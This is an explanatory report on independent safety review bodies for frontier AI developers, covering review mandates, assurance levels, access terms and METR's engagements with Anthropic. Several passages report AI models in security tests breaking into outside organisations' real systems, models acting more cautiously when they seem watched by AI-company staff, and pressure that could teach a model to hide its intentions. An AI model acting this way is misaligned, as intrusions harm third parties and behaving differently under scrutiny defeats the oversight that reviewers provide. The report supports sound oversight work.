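# Independent safety review bodies for frontier AI developers, and how to design their incentives

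## Why outside review of AI developers is proposed, and who does it now

A safety review body is an organisation outside an AI company that examines the company's claims about the dangers of its systems, or how it manages those dangers, and reports what it finds. The handful that exist include government institutes, audit firms and nonprofits funded by donations. All are young, and they mostly have only the powers that the companies under review have agreed to. Members of the United States Congress have proposed another kind, which the government would license.

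### Developers, safety frameworks and risk reports

Frontier developers build AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier by performance, counting any general-purpose system that trails the best by no more than a year. California's SB 53 instead defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A model can therefore be among the best in the world without being a "frontier model" under Californian law. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 took less computing than SB 53's threshold, including some that advanced the frontier.

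A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which risks it tests for and what it does when a model passes a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on the practice. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The planned response includes filters on what the model will answer and controls against theft of the model. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers still write the rules and may change them. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July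 2026.

Anthropic's policy also requires a risk report every three to six months, in which the company makes its case about how much risk its models pose. The report covers the ways a model might cause catastrophe, the evidence about what the model can do and tends to do, the precautions in place, and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff draft the report, and the chief executive and one other officer approve it. The company then publishes a version of the report, from which it may remove material for reasons of law, trade secrecy, public safety or privacy.

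### Tests, red-teaming, audits and reviews

People often use the same names for four different activities. One is a test, or evaluation, in which a model attempts a list of tasks and the testers count its successes. Anthropic's first cybersecurity tests, in February 2025, used 40 "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text.

Red-teamers work without such a list, trying whatever they can think of to make the model misbehave or to find the upper limit of what it can do. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues argued in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) that outsiders need this "searching attitude" because fixed tests go out of date quickly, miss dangers nobody anticipated, and can be gamed. Their example of gaming is Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions limits only during regulators' tests.

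Audits and reviews examine the company as well as the model. An auditor gathers evidence and reports whether the company's statements are accurate and its practices up to standard. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors of frontier AI must have deep and secure access to non-public information. In a review, which is looser, an expert reads the company's argument, checks the evidence behind it, and explains where she agrees and disagrees, so the findings may be more detailed than a pass or fail. A typical example is *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

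The distinction matters because probably no one can yet audit the gravest risks. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. (Cotra is on METR's technical staff but wrote the piece in a personal capacity.) If she is right, much of what is now called auditing is really review, and its value depends on how good the reviewer's judgement is.

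### The argument from information and interest

Outside review is proposed because a developer knows far more about its systems than anyone else, earns money by releasing them, and writes the account of their safety. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish two risks. A company may hide what it knows, as tobacco firms did for some fifty years. It may also fail to discover problems, because the range of possible model behaviour is vast and because it has reasons not to look too hard. Brundage and colleagues describe how the second failure can happen without dishonesty, when managers with a launch date press the safety team to narrow its questions or sign off early, and members of a close-knit group persuade each other to dismiss their doubts.

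One remedy would be to make companies publish more, but some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for withholding material, and names computing and training information as commercially sensitive. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators saw extensive internal data. Anthropic then used its redaction right, a contractual power to remove non-public information from the published text, to take out most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its top-level conclusions. Outside review thus lets someone without a stake in the launch examine evidence the public may not see, and report a conclusion the public can use.

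Cotra objects to the bargain, arguing that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Other researchers cannot correct a conclusion if they cannot see the grounds for it. This is a serious drawback and a reason to redact as little as possible. A reviewer is still needed, though, because some of the evidence, such as the details of how to defeat a safeguard, should stay secret under any arrangement.

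A case from the summer of 2026 shows how much outsiders rely on a developer's own account of its safety failures. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models undergoing security tests had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations. The earliest break-ins dated from April. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs, a search it began only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

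Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, concluded that the public knew of that summer's incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution could have discovered them or forced the companies to disclose them. Both writers campaign for licensed verifiers, and their conclusion slightly overstates the case for the summer as a whole. Hugging Face, the software platform that OpenAI's models had entered, detected and announced the intrusion, although it did not know whose model was responsible until OpenAI came forward (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, also reported an incident from its own work that August.

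The claim holds for Anthropic's three cases. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the definition covers only incidents involving death, bodily injury, catastrophic harm, or a model's deception of its own developer. Stolen credentials and a few hundred rows of someone's data appear to fall outside it, and the reports are in any case exempt from California's public-records law.

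Anthropic did not know about the break-ins for about three months, so a reviewer who had read only the company's own conclusions would have missed them too. The evidence was in the logs. The faulty test environment belonged to Irregular, a contractor that Anthropic uses for evaluations, and neither company had noticed that the environment was connected to the internet. Irregular is an outside firm, but it was helping to run the tests, which is a different job from checking how Anthropic runs them.

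### Who reviews now

The best-known donation-funded evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it depends on developers for access and accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it studies. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and since October 2026 a METR team has had access inside Anthropic close to an employee's.

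Governments have their own testing bodies. In 2023, Britain put £100 million into a task force that became the UK AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the two institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed. This is some of the better evidence that outside scrutiny changes anything, although it concerns faults in particular models, not the soundness of a company's whole case for safety. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone have the expertise, capacity and agility for the work, and they want reviewers to be free of both political and commercial influence.

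Commercial auditors are entering from cybersecurity and consulting, and Anthropic counts the consultancy Accenture among its evaluators. Demand is about to grow. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies have told the White House they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells such assessments, asks who will audit the auditors. A practitioner writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) wants rules that stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both have a financial interest, because established firms would profit from entry requirements. Their worry is still sound, because quick and friendly audits may well sell better under an auditee-pays arrangement, where the company under review chooses and pays its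 reviewer.

Licensed verifiers are meant to address that worry. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would create independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the government to judge whether a developer's safety framework actually keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield expect licensing to lead to a profession of verifiers, with insurers eventually relying on their findings. They also concede that most of the relevant expertise is still inside the companies.

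### What a standing body adds

Any of these organisations could be hired for a single review. A standing body keeps its records and staff between reviews, so it can compare this year's risk report with last year's, notice that a threshold has moved, and recognise a fault at one company that it has already seen at another.

It also has a reputation to lose, because readers can compare its earlier verdicts with what happened later. A consultant on a single contract may be gone before anyone learns whether the advice was right.

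The third advantage is a right to return. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it, and they recommend new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Existing reviewers mostly return by invitation. Anthropic's policy requires outside review in only two cases. The first is when a report covers models that have passed the company's threshold for automated AI research and redactions prevent outsiders from judging its conclusions. The second is when a trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. Anthropic calls outside review an experiment, for which "there are no well-established organizations or procedures". Permanence also has a drawback, since a reviewer who expects to work with the same people for years has more reason to stay on good terms with them.

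### Two ways to fail

That wish to stay on good terms leads to leniency, the better-known way for a reviewer to fail. The standard example is Enron, the energy company whose auditors did not report its fraud. Anderljung and colleagues say the auditors lacked independence from management and had incentives not to criticise it. They also blame formulaic standards and weak oversight of the auditors' work.

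Reflexive criticism, meaning objection regardless of merit, gets much less attention than leniency in writing on AI. A reviewer may drift into it to prove its independence, to attract notice, or because nobody blames it for false alarms. It is also a failure, because it doesn't help readers tell flawed reports from sound ones. Suppose one risk report in five has a serious flaw, and a good reviewer objects to 90 per cent of the flawed reports and 10 per cent of the sound ones. The chance of a serious flaw is then about 69 per cent after an objection and below 3 per cent after an approval. If a reflexive critic objects to 95 per cent of all reports, sound or flawed, the chance stays at 20 per cent either way. If a lenient reviewer objects to 10 per cent of the flawed reports and none of the sound ones, every objection identifies a serious flaw, but the chance of one after an approval is still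 about 18 per cent.

Incentives meant to stop reviewers from being too lenient can make them too critical. Anderljung and colleagues recommend pay that rewards teams for exposing flaws. This is sensible for a red team, because anyone can rerun a successful attack to confirm that it works. There is no such check on whether a company's argument is good enough, so reviewers rewarded for objections will raise them whether or not they are valid.

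Five features of a review body's design affect which way it errs. Its mandate is the question it has to answer, and its access is what it may see and publish. Independence concerns who chooses and pays it, and authority concerns what happens when it finds a problem. These four correspond nearly one to one with the decisions over which Anderljung and colleagues think a developer must give up some control. The fifth feature, calibration, is whether the reviewer's criticism is as frequent and as severe as the actual flaws. Anderljung and colleagues list six requirements for good scrutiny, including expertise, resources and a searching attitude, but none directly rewards a reviewer for being right.

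## Mandate: what the reviewer is asked to judge

A mandate is the question a review body must answer. Two honest reviewers can study the same company in the same month and publish conclusions as different as "complies with its policy" and "poses an unacceptable risk" because they were asked different questions. Whoever writes the mandate decides whether the reviewer checks the company's claims or forms her own view of the risk, whether she looks at one model or the whole company, whose standard she applies, and when the review takes place.

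### The four choices

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing that went into a model, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the systems themselves and the organisation that runs them. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the danger that a model would pursue aims its developer did not intend. They worked solely from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. A reviewer confined to a company's own document can therefore still reject its reasoning, but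 cannot look for what the document leaves out.

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic had announced a wider mandate for evaluators with deep access, who are to publish evidence and their own reasoned conclusions about the risks of building its models. The METR reviewers had taken on their work before the announcement and did not have that access. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposes a mandate between these two. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.) Publicly named experts without conflicts of interest would review the company's risk report, write their own additions or notes, and say in public whether the redactions hide key evidence.

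Whether to review one model or the whole company matters because a developer runs many models at once. An evaluator who tests a single model before release may learn whether it helps people write malicious software, but she will not learn whether the company is already using a stronger model internally with fewer restrictions.

A reviewer can hold a company to its own safety framework or to rules written by someone else. Information security has an outside standard, ISO 27001, and an external body has certified Anthropic under it. There is no equivalent standard for the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover.

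Reviews can take place at a release, at regular intervals or after an incident. The American and British government institutes have tested models before release, and METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in after it happened. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out the weakness of each timetable. If the company picks the date, it can wait until it expects to do well. Staff who know that a review comes every year may behave better for the few weeks around it. A review tied to a release encourages good behaviour when it is most useful, but it can delay the launch, so companies will resist it, and problems can grow unseen between releases. Brundage and colleagues would match the timing to how fast things change. In addition to reviews after releases and incidents, they propose a deep look at governance and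 safety culture once or twice a year, and automatic monitoring of the software settings that can change any day. They also want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when they no longer hold.

### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

Brundage and colleagues set out the fullest published mandate in January 2026. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The relevant standards are the company's own policies, applicable regulations, and industry best practice. An auditor with this mandate can therefore both check claims and form a view, using both internal and external standards. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that perform such assessments or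 might do so, which gives them some interest in defining the job broadly.

The audit covers four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and fraud
- unintended system behaviour, which runs from an AI agent that permanently deletes someone's files to humans losing control of a system altogether
- information security, including theft of a model or of users' data
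- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the encouragement of self-harm

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did no very significant harm. It leaves out slow, society-wide changes, such as the loss of skills through disuse, but is still broader than the law. By their reading, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover misuse and unintended behaviour only in part and social harms not at all. An auditor who checked only for compliance with those laws would therefore have no reason to ask about a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager.

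Their case for judging companies instead of models rests on what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor treats a correct finding about a part as a finding about the whole. They describe four kinds. The auditor may examine the flagship product while a riskier variant runs elsewhere, perhaps an internal tool with broader permissions. She may test a configuration that the company then changes, for instance by loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool. She may find each component safe but miss what they do together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat carries them out in small steps as part of a larger program. Or she may confirm that outsiders cannot abuse the public service but miss that thieves could copy the model from a poorly guarded server and run it without safeguards.

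To avoid these errors, the lead auditor has to examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and governance, meaning who decides what and under which pressures. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 support this argument because they happened during security tests, which a reviewer whose mandate covered only the released product would have had no reason to examine.

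Supporters of the wide mandate acknowledge that there is no standard method for combining findings about models, hardware and governance into one verdict on a company. Brundage and colleagues list this as a research topic. Until such a method exists, a verdict on a whole company will depend more on the auditor's judgement than a verdict on a single test does, and will be harder for a second auditor to check.

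### What each assurance level takes on trust

No auditor can see everything, so Brundage and colleagues want every report to include one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence the review can support.

| Level | What the auditors examine | What they take on trust | Duration and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | One system, which they query in several versions and with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company tells them | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
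| AAL-2 (moderate) | One or more systems in greater depth; samples of training and testing logs; unredacted safety cases; decision records; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them | Months; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | All models, including their internal workings; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year |
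| AAL-4 (very high) | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware itself and unannounced inspections by separate teams | That nobody has found a wholly new method of evasion and that well-studied cryptography holds | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

Sample conclusions accompany the levels and show how they differ. An AAL-1 auditor might report that in three weeks she found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could say that she had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Auditors at both levels can catch mistakes, and those at AAL-2 can also catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but a company that set out to deceive them would probably succeed. AAL-3 is meant to expose most concealment. AAL-4 draws on arms-control treaty verification, and one use Brundage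 and colleagues have in mind is an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

The level says nothing about how well the company did. An auditor can be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible when they wrote, but guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon. The main obstacle is that an auditor at these levels has to know the company has shown her everything that matters, which is hard to establish when someone can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. There are also institutional obstacles, since at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company has to provide the money.

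Actual practice is near the bottom of the scale. Brundage and colleagues count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues arguably falls short of AAL-1, because it drew on a single document and auditors at that level normally test the system themselves.

### Narrower mandates: compliance and confirmation

Homewood and colleagues, a group led by GovAI researchers, discuss reviews that check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. They call these compliance reviews and distinguish them from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough to control the risk.

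Even the narrow question takes work to answer, because the reviewer must first turn promises into things she can check. She can grade each promise as written. This is cheap and easy to follow but leaves much to interpretation. Alternatively, the company can break each promise down into controls, and she can test a random sample of them. To keep a safety case accurate after release, for example, Homewood and colleagues suggest controls such as naming two people to monitor it and reviewing the threats every quarter. A third method is to rate the maturity of each process on a five-step scale, from improvised to best in class, and count the company as compliant if it reaches a target step. Homewood and colleagues think this is probably more than a compliance review needs.

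None of these methods helps if a promise commits the company to nothing. In the version of Anthropic's policy that Homewood and colleagues examined, the company said it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Because of the word "may", the company keeps this promise even if it consults no one. Homewood and colleagues would replace such clauses with if-then commitments that name the condition under which the company must consult someone, and would have reviewers list every promise too vague to test. A reviewer also has to specify which version of a framework she is applying, since a developer may revise its rules several times a year.

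The main advantage of a compliance mandate is that other people can check the reviewer's answer. A second reviewer with the same records should agree on, for example, whether the company held its quarterly review, so both a lenient reviewer and a reflexive critic would be fairly easy to expose. Compliance review also requires less knowledge of AI. Homewood and colleagues rate the large accounting firms high on compliance work and low on AI expertise, and they rate specialist evaluators such as METR the opposite way. For anything beyond a minimal review, they would have an accounting firm lead and bring in specialists.

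The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, sorts outside assessments by what they do for the developer. In confirmation, assessors check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, examine whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, or review the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release. In robustness work, assessors choose their own methods or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. In supplementation, they provide skills or staff the developer lacks.

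This list of techniques is useful, but it is not a mandate for a review body. The Forum says that its report does not cover auditing or regulatory compliance, and it describes its members' practices without prescribing any. Supplementation, the kind of work that Irregular did for Anthropic, is not review. Confirmation has limits, which the Forum acknowledges. Someone who reviews only the design of a test will miss errors in how the company ran it, and someone who reads only the safety argument cannot tell whether the safeguards in use match the design.

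### A company that keeps weak rules

These mandates differ most when a company fully complies with a bad framework. Suppose the framework requires the company to add filters against biological misuse once a model scores above 80 per cent on a multiple-choice virology test. A new model scores 74 per cent, so the company publishes the score and releases the model without filters, as the framework allows. But the test is poor, and the model can guide a novice through laboratory steps that the questions don't cover.

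A compliance reviewer would correctly report full compliance. Listing the vague promises would not help, because this promise is precise.

An assessor doing confirmation would get different results depending on her technique. If she reran the test, she would get 74 again, or close to it. If she reviewed the method, she should object, since the Forum's own example of a doubtful test is one that is supposed to measure the ability to make a weapon but measures general knowledge of microbiology. She would then recommend a better test. Because she works inside the developer's framework, she would be less likely to ask whether the filters should depend on a test score at all. An assessor doing robustness work would probably find the danger by trying the model on realistic tasks, but she would not judge whether the company had kept its rules.

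An auditor with the mandate Brundage and colleagues describe would confirm the score and the compliance, then compare the company's practice with regulation and with the rest of the industry. If other developers add filters earlier, she would report that this one falls short. But the comparison would not reveal the problem if they all rely on the same weak test, and she would have to use the freedom the mandate gives her to set her own measures and criteria.

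Only reviewers with an adequacy mandate, such as the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, have to judge whether the rules keep the risk low enough, which is the question most readers care about. They would report that the rules do not, if someone had told them what level of risk is acceptable.

Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews can create a false sense of security when reviewers wrongly pass a company. Here the compliance reviewer makes no mistake, but the review still creates one, because many people who read that an independent review found full compliance will conclude that the model is safe.

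The compliance mandate can also lead companies to write weaker frameworks. A company with strict, exact rules will break some of them and receive adverse findings that a company with loose rules would avoid. If customers or officials reward clean reports, companies will promise less. The best protection is probably to require separate published verdicts on adequacy and compliance. In a single combined grade, good record-keeping could make up for a weak threshold.

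### Cotra's objection: evidence before verification

An adequacy verdict requires a way to measure the risk. Cotra argued in September 2026 that there isn't one yet for the risk of people losing control of AI systems, and that all the talk of verification and auditing could be "putting the cart before the horse". Companies publish scores on tests of their models' alignment, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has improved the models or only taught them to do well on the tests. No one can confidently put a limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems that improve their successors might suddenly become far more capable. No company's public claims cover all the important questions, so an auditor who verified every claim would still leave large gaps.

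Cotra considers auditing a valuable role for outside groups, but argues that before there can be standards, people need a shared picture of the present risk, what companies are doing about it, and how well that works. She wants outsiders to investigate as scientists would, by forming hypotheses about the risk, finding inventive ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Her model is METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which she thinks gives a careful reader almost as good a basis for judgement as she has. Publication would also let outsiders see which evaluators are good, and help developers learn from one another, since competitors find it legally and socially hard to exchange details in private.

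Other experts share her doubts about method. Krywko reported the same month, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. He also described an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The written reasoning of some older models showed that they had recognised the user, but that of newer models does not. An auditor might therefore reproduce a company's test exactly, get the same reassuring result, and still not know how the model behaves with ordinary users.

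Brundage and colleagues wrote eight months before Cotra, and they concede much of what she says. They agree that there are no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, and that existing regulations contain few substantive standards. They also say that auditing benefits from transparency laws, without which companies might not make claims worth verifying. But they argue that all of this can proceed at the same time. Auditors can use criteria drawn up by experts where official ones are missing, and improve them with experience.

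That answer works well for part of the mandate. A competent auditor can already investigate whether a company followed its release procedure, whether the model it sells is the one it tested, and whether its servers are secure. None of these questions has to wait for a science of loss of control. Cotra's argument is only about that danger, which is part of one of the four risk categories.

The answer is weaker for loss of control itself, because the assurance levels grade how far an auditor has to trust the company, and Cotra's problem would remain even if the company were completely honest. The company's own researchers do not know how to measure the risk either. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best current alignment techniques among the uncertainties remaining at AAL-3. An auditor with access to every log and every model could still be unable to tell whether the training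 had worked.

Stan reports that the companies due to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 have set dates in January for standards of internal control. An auditor who starts on time will have no agreed standard for those controls, and may well fall back on the company's own framework, with the weakness that the virology example shows. It would be better to give her two tasks. She can verify claims about security and procedure and give a verdict now. For loss of control, she should investigate, publish her evidence and say how uncertain she is. That requires the company to show outsiders much more than a certificate of compliance would.

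## Access: what the reviewer may see and publish

"Access" can refer to any of three powers a company can give a reviewer. Seeing means examining the models, the reasoning they write out before answering, training records and internal documents, and talking to staff. Choosing means deciding which of these to examine, instead of accepting whatever the company hands over. Publishing means telling the public what the reviewer found and the evidence for it.

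How much a reviewer may see and how much it may publish can differ widely. In 2025, METR tested the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without any involvement from their developers. It could run the tests it liked and nobody could edit the results, but it had no access to training records or staff. At Anthropic in 2026, METR's evaluators studied internal data and interviewed employees for eleven weeks, but could not publish most of their best evidence. A developer may also refuse access entirely. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

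### What there is to see

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for covert behaviour against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is not enough, for three reasons. Evaluators need to examine the whole company, a model with aims of its own could tamper with its successor's training long before release, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Apollo adds that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

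Its remedy is to use embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Apollo Research has been preparing to become one, so it stands to gain from the proposal, but its reasons hold regardless of who does the work.

Even testing the finished product can require more access than an ordinary user has. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that an outsider may need a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to reproduce a test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports her warning that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one if it has a better harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent.

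Even when reviewers can see everything, someone must decide what they examine. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and publish the results. This focuses the work on statements that can be checked. But because the developer makes the claims, it also partly decides what gets examined, and evaluators may miss a danger that the claims don't cover unless they can add questions of their own.

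### METR's engagements with developers

METR has tested models in partnership with developers since March 2023, when it examined GPT-4 and Claude. In October 2025 it published its first review of a developer's risk report. The terms of access have changed considerably since then, but not always in the same direction.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Developer's power over the text | Time |
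|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal critique, sample test data, written answers, one structured staff interview | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | About ten weeks |
| 12 March 2026 | Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto or redact | About four weeks |
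| 8 May 2026 | Anthropic's argument about automated research | A non-public supplement, plus material from the March review | Veto or redact | About nine weeks |
| 19 May 2026 | AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | The best internal models with their raw reasoning; private information on use and monitoring | No right of approval; could redact its own information or leave silently | One-month assessment window |
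| 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's argument about misalignment | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact | Within three months of the August risk report |
| 5 November 2026 | The pace of AI research at Anthropic | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews | Redact any non-public information | Eleven weeks |

The pilot concerned sabotage, meaning actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic began by sharing material it had already written. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators then sent back an assurance checklist, which listed the assumptions on which their judgement would depend. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one. Two of the assumptions were that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that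 would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that it had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning.

A company could give false answers, so METR asked Anthropic to let employees read them, and sought interviews with employees who had not read them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other staff in private. By publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose beliefs broadly matched the company's answers but gave them only weak support.

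Being able to ask follow-up questions was more useful. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its intentions instead of changing them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An evaluator who could only read what the company supplied would have received the first answer or none. METR was free to publish its checklist but not the answers, so readers know only a little of what it learned.

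Anthropic also invited METR to comment publicly on the cuts in the risk report itself. METR applied four tests:

- how much the company had removed, and of what kind
- whether its stated reasons were sound
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency
- whether they affected any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report

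It found the cuts fairly small and justified on balance. But it recommended summarizing one removed passage, about how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between models. Anthropic added a description of the evidence it had shared.

In the pilot, METR had understood Anthropic's check of METR's text as a guard against leaks. The terms of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, went further by letting Anthropic veto the review altogether, which it did not do. METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between two models, and wrote that this removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also had mild complaints about the five cuts in Anthropic's report. It thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside, and that the label "public safety reasons" on another should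 also have mentioned operational security.

Anthropic revised its risk report after reading METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions, and METR (2026) advised readers to rely on the review of the original. Publishing both is good practice, because readers who saw only the later review would not have known how much outside criticism had improved the report.

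The May review shows why a count of redactions can mislead. The section under review had no specific redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on evidence the public could not see. Its main support was a survey of 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon stand in for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. The company had already disclosed that five had at first answered otherwise and that it had followed up with them. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's summary was inaccurate.

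The questionnaire, which METR also saw privately, had a larger flaw. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest estimate employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 45 per cent and one who put it at zero would have ticked the same box. The public summary did not mention this. METR's view was still partial because Anthropic supplied only summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence did not establish its claim of very low risk, although other evidence persuaded METR that the claim was right.

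### Four companies and no right of approval

The terms changed most in May 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their consent, and made some minor edits in response.

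No company could block the public report, but each could limit it in two ways. It could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. It could also leave silently at any time before it approved the use of that information and, as METR acknowledges, for any reason. Readers therefore know which four companies stayed, but not whether any others started and left.

METR staff had much more say over where to look in two other exercises. One employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. An attacker has to look for weak points the company has not listed, which a reader of a risk report can rarely do.

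### Employee-like access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks, and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but because it decides whether a passage falls into one, the categories limit its redactions less than they would if someone else decided.

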